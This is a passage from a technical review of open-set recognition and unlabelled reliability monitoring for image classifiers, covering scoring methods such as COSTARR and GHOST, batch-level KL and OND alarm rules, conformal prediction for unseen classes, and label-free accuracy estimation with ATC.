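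COSTARR therefore joins the embedding and its weighted version into one vector and takes the cosine similarity between this vector and the average such vector for the predicted class. It rescales this similarity and the highest logit to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplies them. In the example, the typical dog has a similarity of 1 and the fox about 0.87. For one real class, the average logits were 8.96 for members and 8.14 for unknown images, while the average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37.

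COSTARR had the highest OOSA in all 20 combinations of five networks and four collections of unknown images. Some margins were tiny (0.756 against PostMax's 0.755 in one case), but with ResNet-50 on NINCO, COSTARR scored 0.693, plain softmax 0.675 and PostMax 0.623, so PostMax can do worse than the softmax baseline on an ordinary network.

The tests in which Rabinowitz and colleagues removed parts of COSTARR are more informative about whether modelling tails helps. One version used only the cosine similarity between the embedding and the class averages, which is close to OpenMax without the Weibull distribution. It matched or beat PostMax in all 12 comparisons of the area under the OSCR curve. The full method increased that area by a further 0.001 to 0.027. These results support the idea that most of the useful information comes from comparing the embedding with the class averages. They give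 weaker support to the attenuation hypothesis, which holds that the weighted and unweighted features are both needed.

Several of these collections contain images that overlap with ImageNet's own classes, which affects every method's score. *COSTARR* cites a 2023 audit by Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, which found this overlap in over 40% of the images in the easy and hard collections mentioned above and in 59.5% of those in Places. A detector may be right to accept such an image, but the acceptance is counted as an error. If 40% of the "unknown" images were really typical known ones, a perfect detector would get an AUROC of only about 0.80. GHOST's 0.84 is above that, so many of the overlapping images must be untypical. Even so, small differences between methods on these collections mean little, and NINCO is the better guide.

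### When the embeddings shrink

PostMax's premise that unknown images have longer embeddings is not a general fact. Van den Bergh and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on the protocols of Bisgin and colleagues and found shorter embeddings for unknown images than for known ones. PostMax nevertheless did well with ordinary training. A likely reason is that a logit without a constant term equals

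$$z_c = \lVert\varphi\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert \cos\alpha_c$$

where $w_c$ holds the weights of class $c$ and $\alpha_c$ is the angle between the embedding and those weights. Dividing by the embedding's length leaves mainly the angle. PostMax then works whenever unknown images point in a different direction from known ones, and if their embeddings are also longer, it removes a misleading influence. If their embeddings are shorter, the division throws away a useful clue, but the angle may still be enough.

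The study's main purpose was to combine five ways of training a network with five ways of scoring its output. Without negative images in training, the two choices were almost independent. GHOST, for example, improved results by about the same amount with every training method. With negative images, the choice of training method could ruin the scores. Two popular methods, Outlier Exposure and ObjectoSphere, lead the network to give negative images embeddings of small magnitude. When negative classes resemble known ones, the embeddings of the known classes shrink too, which van den Bergh and colleagues call magnitude collapse.

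They reproduced the collapse with handwritten digits as known classes and the letters a to m as negative classes. The digit 1 looks like "i" and "l", and 9 looks like "g". With the two training methods, the CCR for the digit 1 fell to between 58.1% and 88.7%, depending on the scoring method, while digits without a similar letter stayed above 96.7%. No later scoring method can separate a 1 from an "l" once the network has pushed both towards zero.

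This hurt PostMax most, because it depends on embedding lengths. On the hardest ImageNet protocol, it lost 1.2 percentage points of OSCR area with ObjectoSphere training. It also had the largest gain, 8.3 points, when the network instead had one extra output for all negative images. That output prevents the collapse, since the network needs long embeddings to give any class, including the negative one, a probability near 1. Bisgin and colleagues had found this kind of training inferior, but they gave the classes different weights and did not test it with PostMax or GHOST.

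These effects did not appear in the usual small tests, which provide much of the earlier evidence for open-set methods. On small CIFAR photographs, training with negative images raised the OSCR area by up to 5.9 points, and the choice of score mattered less. On the hardest ImageNet protocol, the same kind of training often scored below the baseline.

### Error guarantees without a tail

All of these scores need a threshold, and fitting the tail is one way to attach an error rate to it. Conformal prediction is another. It ranks the score of a new image against the scores of labelled images and outputs a set of possible labels, such as {dog, wolf}, that contains the right one with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where the user chooses $\alpha$. The score can come from any model. The guarantee requires only exchangeability, which means that the new image and the labelled ones were equally likely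 to arrive in any order.

Standard conformal methods list only labels that have already occurred, so they miss every image of a new class. If half of the new images belong to unseen classes, the sets contain the right label at most 50% of the time, even if the user asked for 90%. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, add a "joker" that stands for all unseen labels. To decide when a set can omit the joker, they test the hypothesis that the label is new. The simplest version of the test ignores the image and uses only the $n$ existing labels:

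$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{M_1 + 1}{n + 1}$$

Here $M_1$ is the number of labels that have occurred exactly once. The idea goes back to the Good–Turing estimator, which ecologists use to estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to an unseen species. If many species have been seen only once, there are likely others that have not been seen yet. With 999 labelled uploads and 79 categories that occur once, $p_{\text{new}}$ is 0.08. If the user allows an error of 0.05 for this test, every set has to include the joker.

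A second version uses the new image, counting only those of the 79 images that look at least as much like the common categories as the new one does. If nine do, the p-value is 10/1000, or 0.01, and the set can leave out the joker. Similar tests determine whether the set can contain the joker alone. The error allowances for the tests and for the ordinary prediction set add up to $\alpha$. Xie and colleagues also propose tuning these allowances on the data, which gives more useful sets but may in theory break the guarantee.

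The guarantee is an average over all images, so if 5% of images belong to new classes and $\alpha$ is 10%, a method could miss every one of them and still meet the guarantee. Exchangeability is a larger obstacle for an image classifier, because it requires the labelled images to be a fair sample of what arrives later, including rare categories. ImageNet has hundreds of images for every class, so $M_1$ is zero and the test would almost always rule out a new label, however many foxes appear in operation. Exchangeability also fails if the share of unknown images rises after the labelling, and reliability assessment is supposed to detect that rise.

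Conformal outlier tests instead assume that known images are exchangeable with one another, and they allow unknown images to come from any distribution. They can limit how often the system rejects a known image, as Vignotto and Engelke's classifiers do, but they don't guarantee how many unknown images it catches. A fitted tail can still help with error rates too low to check by counting known images, provided its assumptions hold.

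### Limits that better scores do not remove

Li and colleagues would consider most of this progress irrelevant. Their objection to softmax scores and embedding distances also covers scores that combine logits with features, as GHOST and COSTARR do, as well as larger models, more data and training with outliers. They argue that all of these approaches address the wrong question and leave some errors irreducible. They also find that generative models, which estimate how probable an image is, have their own fundamental limitations.

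The results above answer part of this. COSTARR's gains suggest that some errors arise because the last layer discards information in the embedding, which a better score can recover. Training with an extra output for negative images also brings the network's task closer to deciding whether an image belongs to any known class, and it improved results even with hard unknowns. But neither approach helps when known and unknown images have the same embedding, and Van den Bergh and colleagues accept that no score can separate such images. GHOST still let through 35% of NINCO images at a useful level of accuracy, so Li and colleagues' objection could still apply to many unknown images.

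Vision-language models have a different form of the same problem. A model like CLIP embeds both images and text, and it classifies a photograph by finding the most similar name in a list that the user supplies. An operator who learns about foxes can add the word "fox" without retraining the model. Until then, the model picks the best of "cat", "dog" and "horse", just like the earlier network, even if it saw thousands of foxes in training. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested such models in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* and found that they often misclassified objects missing from the list. Making the list much longer made performance worse. A model that answers in free text has no such list, but a shop that needs one of its own categories has to supply them, and the model's answer that none of them fits can be wrong.

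Detectors are also vulnerable to deliberate interference. A detector computes its score from the pixels, so an attacker can look for small changes, often invisible to people, that raise the score of an unknown image. In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) tested six detectors and found that altered images pushed false positive rates as high as 100%. Some of the alterations were ordinary corruptions that no attacker had designed. Training classifiers to resist such changes helped, but it made the detection of unaltered unknown images somewhat worse.

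Later researchers trained detectors on altered unfamiliar images, and some developed methods that can prove an upper limit on the score, but only for sufficiently small changes to an image. Fitting a Weibull or Pareto curve does not protect against such changes, because an attacker who can move an image's embedding towards the average embedding of dog images also moves it out of the tail.

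## Judging reliability from a batch of scores

A detector that accepts a third of unknown images as known can still show that the share of unknown images has grown, because it detects the other two thirds. Jafarzadeh and colleagues rely on this in five assessment rules. Each rule reduces the highest class scores of all images in a batch to a single number and labels the classifier unreliable when that number crosses a threshold. Two of the rules need only the softmax scores that an ordinary classifier already produces, while the other three need an EVM.

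### The average softmax score

The baseline rule averages the highest softmax probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ of the $N$ images in a batch:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

It raises an alarm when $\mu$ falls to a threshold $M$, which the operator chooses using validation batches with a known mix of images. Unknown images tend to score lower, so $\mu$ should fall as their share grows.

The average score of a batch can stay the same even when individual scores change a lot. Suppose every image in one batch scores 0.80, while another batch has 80 images at 0.95 and 20 at 0.20. Both batches average 0.80, but the second, with its 20 low scores, probably contains many unknown images.

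### KL divergence between two Gaussians

KL divergence compares the whole distribution of scores in the batch, $p(x)$, with the distribution in the training set, $q(x)$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \int p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Jafarzadeh and colleagues approximate both by Gaussians, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for the batch, and $m$ and $s$ for the training set. The integral then becomes

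$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{s}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - m)^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

and the rule raises an alarm when this reaches a threshold $\kappa$. With a training mean of 0.80 and deviation of 0.25, a batch with mean 0.75 and deviation 0.28 gives

$$\ln\frac{0.25}{0.28} + \frac{0.0784 + 0.0025}{0.125} - 0.5 = -0.113 + 0.647 - 0.5 \approx 0.034$$

The lower mean contributes 0.020 of this and the wider spread 0.014. The batch with 20 low scores has the same mean as the training set, so comparing averages would not detect the change, but its deviation of 0.30 produces a divergence of 0.038.

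The formula squares the difference between the means, so the direction of the difference doesn't affect the result. A batch with mean 0.85 and deviation 0.28 also gives 0.034, and a fall in the share of unknown images could set off the alarm.

How much this matters depends on the reference. In the published pseudocode, $m$ and $s$ come from the training images, which a network usually scores higher than new images of the same classes. Suppose the training scores have mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.10, and a normal batch in operation has mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.25. The normal batch then has a divergence of 2.8. A batch with more unknown images (0.75 and 0.28) has a divergence of 4.4, and one with fewer (0.85 and 0.22) has 1.6. With this reference, the divergence rises and falls with the share of unknown images, but the operator has to set $\kappa$ well above zero because normal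 batches also diverge from the training scores.

Chance also produces some divergence. If the scores were Gaussian and the reference matched normal operation, the divergence of a normal batch of $N$ images would exceed the threshold $\kappa$ with a probability of about $e^{-N\kappa}$. With 100 images and a threshold of 0.034, that happens in 3% of normal batches, so about half of all sequences of 20 normal batches would contain a false alarm. A threshold of 0.076 would reduce that share to 1%.

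Softmax scores are far from Gaussian because they cannot exceed 1 and pile up there. Jafarzadeh and colleagues therefore describe their model as a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve cut off at the limits of the scale, and say they estimate it by matching moments. Their pseudocode instead uses the plain mean and standard deviation of the scores, so it is unclear which version they ran. The choice changes the inputs to the formula. For example, a Gaussian centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, cut off at 1, produces scores with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of only 0.15.

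### The same formula with EVM scores

The third rule applies the KL formula to the highest class probability from the EVM. These scores have two peaks, so a Gaussian fits them even less well. But because only the scores change and the formula stays the same, the rule still shows what the EVM adds.

The EVM in this work multiplies distances to other classes by 0.45 instead of 0.5. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* that if each class extends half the distance to the nearest known class, there is no space for an undiscovered class between them. Of the five multipliers they tried, from 0.40 to 1.0, 0.45 best separated known from unknown validation images.

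The fourth rule uses both scores of each image and models them jointly as a two-dimensional Gaussian. If $\boldsymbol\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean vector and covariance matrix of the batch, and $\mathbf m$ and $S$ those of the training set, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname{tr}(S^{-1}\Sigma) + (\boldsymbol\mu-\mathbf m)^{\top}S^{-1}(\boldsymbol\mu-\mathbf m) - 2 + \ln\frac{\det S}{\det \Sigma}\right]$$

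(This is the standard formula. The expanded version in the paper's supplement has $(\sigma-s)^2$ where $\sigma^2-s^2$ belongs, which can make the result negative.)

The joint rule can detect a change in the correlation between the two scores. An unknown image with a high softmax score and a low EVM score weakens that correlation. If the correlation drops from 0.8 to 0.5 while both means and standard deviations stay the same, the joint divergence is 0.30, but the divergence for each score alone is zero. In the tests, however, the joint rule did not do significantly better than the simpler ones, and Jafarzadeh and colleagues advise against it because it takes more computation.

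### OND and the excess over a cut-off

The fifth rule, open-world novelty detection (OND), ignores all images with high EVM scores. It converts each score into a novelty value $u_i = 1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is now the EVM's highest class probability, and measures how far this exceeds a cut-off $\Delta$. It averages the excess over the whole batch and subtracts an allowance for the expected share $\rho$ of unknown images:

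$$\varepsilon = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\{0,\,u_i-\Delta\} - \rho\,(1-\Delta)\right\}$$

For example, in a batch of 100 images with a cut-off of 0.5 and an expected share of 1%, five images score 0.1 and the rest score above 0.5. Each of the five has a novelty of 0.9 and an excess of 0.4, so the average excess over the batch is 0.020. Subtracting the allowance of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 leaves $\varepsilon$ = 0.015. The result is the same whether the other 95 images score 0.55 or 0.99. OND raises an alarm when $\varepsilon$ reaches a threshold $\Xi$, so it reacts only to increases.

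The derivation assumes that known images never have low scores. If that were true, the whole excess would come from unknown images and could not exceed $\rho(1-\Delta)$, the value reached when every unknown image scores 0. But a classifier that gives 0.1 to five odd-looking dogs in every hundred known images would have the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.015 with no unknown images. An unknown image that scores above 0.5, meanwhile, adds nothing to the excess.

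Tuning $\Xi$ on real batches can correct for odd-looking dogs that appear regularly. It also makes $\rho$ partly redundant, because the rule raises an alarm whenever the average excess reaches $\Xi + \rho(1-\Delta)$. Raising $\rho$ from 1% to 3% has the same effect as raising $\Xi$ by 0.01. Jafarzadeh and colleagues say OND has an operational advantage because it is easy to tune to an expected share of unknown images. Using that share is a convenient way to express the threshold, but it doesn't let the rule detect anything it would otherwise miss.

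They set $\Delta$ to 0.5 without tuning. The reduced EVM covers every training image with a probability of at least 0.7, so no training image has a novelty above 0.3, though new images of known classes might. They took 0.3 and 0.7 as the limits for $\Delta$ and chose the midpoint.

None of the five rules fits an extreme value distribution to the lowest scores in a batch. They use extreme value theory only through the EVM, and Jafarzadeh and colleagues list replacing the Gaussian assumption with extreme value theory as future work.

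### Alarms that stay on

Every rule keeps its most extreme value so far, which is the highest value for the KL rules and OND and the lowest average for the baseline. Once a rule has raised an alarm, it therefore keeps reporting "unreliable" until someone resets it, even if every later batch is normal.

The running maximum does not make the rules more sensitive, because it first crosses the threshold when a single batch does. Twenty consecutive batches just below the threshold would never cause an alarm. Sequential change detectors, by contrast, add up evidence over time. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes such a detector for vehicles. Its detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the required time between false alarms.

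### The ImageNet test

Jafarzadeh and colleagues tested the rules with EfficientNet-B3, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of the 2012 edition of ImageNet. The unknown images came from the 2010 edition. Earlier researchers had counted 360 of its classes as missing from the 2012 edition, but many of these appeared there under another name or as part of a broader class, as with "ax" and "hatchet". Jafarzadeh and colleagues ran the classifier on the 2010 classes and picked out those for which it assigned more than 10% of the images to a single 2012 class. A person then checked whether the two classes were the same. This left 166 unknown classes.

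Each run was a stream of 4,000 images, normally in 40 batches of 100. The first 2,000 images included 20 unknown ones, or 1%. The share then jumped to a fixed level between 2% and 25%. The 24 levels tested were one percentage point apart, with 10,000 runs for each. An alarm counted as on time in batch 21, false before it, and late after it. Two other measures were the distance between the alarm and the true change, and "total accuracy", the proportion of batches that a rule labelled correctly.

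Total accuracy penalizes missed and early alarms too lightly. A rule that never raises an alarm scores 50%, and one that raises it three batches too early scores 92.5%. Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, argue against such measures for streams with a single change. They count a run as correct only if the first alarm comes after the change, and they report the delay separately. An early alarm fails the run however close it comes, because the system has no information about how many normal inputs remain. The total detection rate of Jafarzadeh and colleagues, which adds on-time and late alarms, also excludes early ones and is a better guide than total accuracy.

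In the main comparison, each rule's threshold was chosen to maximise total detection of a rise to 2%. The average softmax score had by far the lowest detection rate, on-time rate and total accuracy. KL on softmax scores, KL on EVM scores and OND did similarly well, though KL on EVM scores detected slightly more of the small rises and OND placed the larger ones slightly more accurately.

The rules' performance differed more on smaller batches. With Jafarzadeh and colleagues' batches of 20 and 25 images, and thresholds that limited false alarms to 1%, KL on softmax scores did clearly worse than KL on EVM scores, while OND did about as well as the latter. The two KL rules use the same formula, so the gap must come from the scores. EVM scores remained reasonably stable down to batches of 20, whereas softmax scores needed larger batches.

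OND is itself an average, apart from the cut-off, and it matched KL on the same EVM scores, so the baseline's poor result does not prove that averages are too crude for the task. OND's advantage over the baseline may come from ignoring ordinary variation among high scores, from the EVM, or from both. The comparison did not include a plain average of EVM scores or OND applied to softmax scores, either of which would have helped to separate these explanations.

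With thresholds strict enough to prevent all false alarms, even the best rule missed the change in 5.68% of tests. When the share of unknown images jumped to 25%, no rule detected the change on time in every test. Jafarzadeh and colleagues attribute both failures to unknown images whose features overlap with those of known ones.

### What a perfect detector could do

Some failures would occur even without any overlap, because a batch of 100 is a small sample. Imagine an oracle that knows whether each image is unknown and raises an alarm when a batch contains five or more unknown images. In normal operation a batch contains one on average, and five or more turn up in about 0.3% of batches. Over the 20 batches before the change, that amounts to a false alarm in roughly 5% of runs. In the remaining runs, the binomial distribution gives these chances of an alarm:

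| Share of unknown images after the change | Alarm in the first batch | Alarm within 20 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 65% |
| 3% | 18% | 98% |
| 5% | 56% | over 99% |
| 10% | 98% | over 99% |
| 25% | over 99% | over 99% |

A rule that judges each batch separately cannot do better than this without more false alarms, because scores carry no more information about the share of unknown images than a perfect count does. A batch with 3% unknown images is hard to tell from a normal one, since about one normal batch in twelve contains three or more unknown images. Even 5% is small by the standards of related work. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026), which looks for new classes in streams of tabular data, treats it as an extreme case.

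If the oracle's threshold were chosen to maximise total detection of a rise to 2%, as in the main comparison, it would fall from five unknown images to four. The oracle would then detect about two thirds of the changes and raise false alarms in between a quarter and a third of runs. False alarms would be just as frequent in the runs that jump to 25%, because the first 2,000 images have the same mix in every setting. Some of the published failures to detect the jump to 25% on time may therefore be early alarms caused by the choice of threshold.

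The 5.68% figure cannot apply to the smallest rises in the share of unknown images. To avoid any false alarm in 10,000 runs, the oracle would need a cut-off of eight or nine unknown images, and it would then miss at least 98% of rises to 2%. Jafarzadeh and colleagues do not say which shares the figure covers.

Overlap between the scores of known and unknown images explains late alarms after a large jump. When the share of unknown images jumps to 25%, the first batch contains fewer than ten of them less than once in 10,000 runs, so an oracle that recognizes every unknown image would practically never be late. A detector that flags 60% of unknown images and 10% of known ones would be late more often. It flags 10 or 11 images in a normal batch, so its alarm threshold must be 20 to keep false alarms as rare as with the oracle's threshold of five. With that threshold, the detector is on time in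 about three quarters of runs after a jump to 25%, but in only 2% after a rise to 5%, compared with 56% for the oracle.

Better scores for single images should therefore improve batch assessment considerably. Suppose GHOST rejects 65% of unknown images and softmax rejects 49%, as on the NINCO images, and both reject 5% of known images. If an alarm requires 13 rejections per 100 images, the chance of noticing on time that the share of unknown images has risen to 10% is about 30% with GHOST and 15% with softmax. Jafarzadeh and colleagues expected their rules to work with any good score, but they wrote before GHOST existed.

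### Batch size and delay

Larger batches are less noisy but take longer to fill. The table shows how likely the oracle is to raise an alarm within 100 images after the change, with cut-offs that cause false alarms in at most 1% of runs.

| Batch size | Cut-off | Rise to 5% | Rise to 10% | Rise to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8% | 51% | over 99% |
| 25 | 4 | 13% | 66% | over 99% |
| 100 | 6 | 38% | 94% | over 99% |

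For small rises, one batch of 100 is much better than five batches of 20, because each new batch discards the evidence from the previous one. For a jump to 25%, batches of 20 are better, because the oracle has a 78% chance of detecting the jump in the first batch, when a batch of 100 would still need 80 more images. Jafarzadeh and colleagues chose 100 as a good balance for ImageNet. The best size depends on how fast images arrive and how large a change the operator needs to notice quickly.

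A system in continuous use also has no fixed end to its normal period, so the time between false alarms is more useful than a rate per run. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses this measure. The oracle with a cut-off of five and batches of 100 would raise a false alarm about every 29,000 images, or several times a day for a site that receives 100,000 uploads daily.

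In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) found the same effect of batch size with other statistical tests. They trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and fed them windows of 16, 32 or 64 images from another collection with the same classes. Larger windows generally improved detection. The Cramér–von Mises test worked well with only 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance detected few shifts until the windows were larger.

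Single-image scores separated the two collections only moderately, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77, which supports the idea that batches can reveal shifts that single images cannot. But every image in a shifted window came from the new collection, which is far easier to detect than a rise from 1% to 5%. Almansour and Tonguz measured computing time but not the time needed to collect the images. A drone that classifies one image per second needs more than a minute to fill a window of 64, which could easily be longer than the computing time.

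### Streams unlike the test

Almost all the evidence for the five rules comes from one network and one collection of 166 unknown classes. Independent tests on other images are hard to find, although researchers later adapted the KL comparison to a simulated control task. Related methods keep the general approach but change the statistic. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) merges several single-image scores into one, then uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure the largest gap between that score's cumulative distributions in a reference window and a new one. The test needs no Gaussian assumption, but it also does not distinguish the direction of a shift.

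Drawing 10,000 runs per setting gives precise averages for those classes but little information about others. Jafarzadeh and colleagues chose the thresholds and the EVM's distance multiplier using validation data that included unknown images. They do not describe testing on unknown classes that differ from those used for tuning.

All the changes in the test were sudden. The rules can still detect a gradual rise, because they compare each batch with a fixed reference rather than the previous batch. If the share grew from 1% by one percentage point per batch, the oracle with a cut-off of five would have raised an alarm in about half of all runs by the time the share reached 4%. But "on time" has no clear meaning for a gradual change, so the operator would have to decide what share is high enough to need attention.

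Correlated images are a bigger problem. Suppose users upload albums, and the 20 unknown images in the normal period come as two albums of ten fox photographs each. No matter how the albums are split across batches, at least one batch will contain five or more foxes, so the oracle will raise a false alarm in every run, even though the long-run share of unknown images is still exactly 1%.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows how large the effect of order can be. Detector thresholds that gave false alarms in 5% of runs on shuffled data gave them in 68% to 99% of runs on two datasets in their original order. Calibrating the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but also nearly all the ability to detect the change of interest. Dependence between neighbouring inputs explained part of the problem, and real drift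 in the data explained more. These detectors use labels that arrive late, so the figures do not apply to score-based rules, but calibrating those rules on shuffled batches carries the same risk.

The test also had no covariate shift, such as fog, which may trigger any of the five rules even when there are no new classes. Better statistics can't always distinguish such shifts from new classes. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that harmless drift among known images and an influx of unknown ones can produce exactly the same unlabelled stream. This happens when the unknown images have the same distribution as the rarest known ones. If the network gives the same outputs for foxes as for unusual dogs, no rule based only on those outputs can distinguish an influx of foxes from an increase in unusual dogs. A person can tell which it is by looking at twenty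 of the low-scoring images.

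## Estimating accuracy or harmful change without labels

An influx of foxes matters to a pet site mainly because it leads to wrong labels. Instead of looking for foxes, the operator could try to monitor accuracy directly. Methods for doing so answer three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Has the distribution of the images changed?
- Has accuracy fallen?
- Has accuracy fallen by more than the operator will tolerate?

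Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of images, the operator tolerates a loss of five percentage points, and a week of fog lowers accuracy to 78%. The images have changed and accuracy has fallen, but the loss is within the operator's tolerance. If a new camera makes the colours slightly warmer, the images have also changed, but accuracy may not have fallen.

### Changes in the network's outputs

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, looked for changes of any kind. They reduced each image to a few numbers and applied a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. Of the reductions they tried, the classifier's softmax output worked best overall. They ran one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per class, on the probabilities assigned to that class. Ten classes give ten p-values, so to keep false alarms at 5% they reported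 a change only if the smallest was below 0.05/10, or 0.005.

One study altered images of digits and small photographs in several ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing most of one class. Tests on the softmax outputs detected 47% of the changes when given 100 images and 79% when given 10,000, compared with 36% and 72% for tests on raw pixels. Changes that affected only a tenth of the images were harder to find, and the softmax tests detected 25% of them with 100 images and 54% with 1,000.

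These tests need no labels for the new images and can react to both unknown classes and fog, but they also react to harmless changes. In one experiment, the old and new images showed objects from opposite sides. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier did just as well on the new images. Rabanser and colleagues even found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes lean differently.

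One way to judge whether a change is harmful is to train a second network to tell new images from old ones, then measure the classifier's accuracy on the images that look most clearly new. This requires labels for those images, which are far fewer than the whole sample. Because they are also the most altered, accuracy on them may be lower than on the whole stream.

### Average thresholded confidence

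The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to take the network's highest softmax probability for each image and average these over all the images. This estimate is correct if the network is calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.8. Developers can calibrate a network on old images, but it seldom stays calibrated on new kinds of images.

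Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works as follows:

1. Score a set of labelled validation images and measure the classifier's accuracy on them.
2. Choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of validation images scoring below $t$ equals the error rate.
3. Score the new images. The share that falls below $t$ is the estimated error rate.

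Suppose ten validation images have scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.40, and the classifier is wrong on two of them. A threshold of 0.60 matches this error count because two scores fall below it. If ten new images score 0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.75, 0.62, 0.58, 0.52, 0.45, 0.41 and 0.35, five fall below the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. The average score would give an estimate of 64%.

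ATC can estimate accuracy correctly even if its threshold doesn't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the two wrong answers in the validation set scored 0.90 and 0.40. One wrong answer is then above the threshold and one correct answer, at 0.55, is below it, so they cancel out in the count. ATC stays accurate as long as these two kinds of error continue to cancel out on the new images.

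Another approach compares two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. If they disagree on 18 of 100 new images, the estimated error rate is 18%. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek, Jiang and colleagues extended this idea by plotting the agreement between pairs of networks on new images against their agreement on old ones. For many datasets the points lay close to a line, and accuracy on new and old images followed nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an operator can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy. If 90% agreement on old images corresponds to 75% on new ones, a network with 90% accuracy on old images should have about 75% accuracy on new ones. The researchers do not claim that the pattern is universal, but an operator can at least check whether the agreement points form a line.

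Garg and colleagues compared several estimates. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after calibration on old images.

| New images | Average probability | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet classes, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images of land use | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
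| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

New subgroups belong to known classes but were absent from training, such as huskies for a network that learned "dog" from terriers and hounds. ATC is the best method in every row, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large for an operator who wants to notice a five-point drop in accuracy. The subgroup results also cover only images that have a correct label among the network's classes, which an image of a fox would not have.

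In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), average confidence also did worse than a newer method that compares the detector's outputs with the distribution of labels in the training data. The newer method kept most of its errors below ten percentage points as conditions changed, but its reference distribution cannot represent a new class.

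### Why no estimate works for every change

Garg and colleagues proved that no one can determine a classifier's accuracy on a new distribution without further assumptions, even if they know the old distribution of images and labels and the new distribution of images exactly, because they still don't know the distribution of labels given each new image. If two such label distributions are possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other. The unlabelled images are identical in both cases, so any estimator must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one.

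Consider a crude network that calls every outdoor photograph "dog" and every indoor one "cat". In the reference period, half the photographs show dogs, and 90% of dog photographs and 40% of cat photographs are outdoors. The network is therefore right 75% of the time, and 65% of the photographs are outdoors. Later, the outdoor share rises to 80%, for one of two reasons:

- More users upload dogs, and photographs within each class look the same as before. Dogs must then make up 80% of uploads, and accuracy rises to 84%.
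- Users take more photographs outdoors, and an outdoor photograph is as likely to show a dog as before. Accuracy then falls to 73%.

A change in the mix of classes is called label shift, and a change in the images that leaves the label probabilities for any given image fixed is called covariate shift. An operator who knows which has happened can reweight the old labelled images to calculate the new accuracy. But the network's outputs look the same in both cases, and a method that is correct for one shift gives the wrong accuracy under the other.

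This problem also affects photographs, because the right label can change even for identical pictures, for example if a shop starts to count hiking shoes as trainers. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes an example in which random errors corrupt the labels while the inputs keep the same distribution, so no test on the inputs could detect the change. The covariate shift assumption also requires every kind of new image to occur in the old data. It fails for foxes, because the old data contains no labelled foxes whose weight could be increased.

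Newer methods still need assumptions. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance commonly assume that the label probabilities for a given input stay fixed. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that, if the shift can take any form, guaranteeing an error rate for each class requires some labelled images from the new distribution.

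### Testing for harm with true labels

An operator who can get labels, even late ones, can test for a harmful change with few assumptions. The main difficulty is repeated testing. A conventional lower limit on the error rate may have a 10% chance of being too high when it is calculated once. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated recalculating the limit as data arrives, and the chance that it was too high at least once soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the planned checks keeps the overall chance within 10% but makes real changes harder to detect.

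They use a confidence sequence instead, which is a series of limits that all hold at once with a chosen probability. Let $U$ be an upper limit on the error rate in the reference period, $L_t$ the lower limit on the average error rate over the first $t$ new images, and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated increase. The alarm goes off when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

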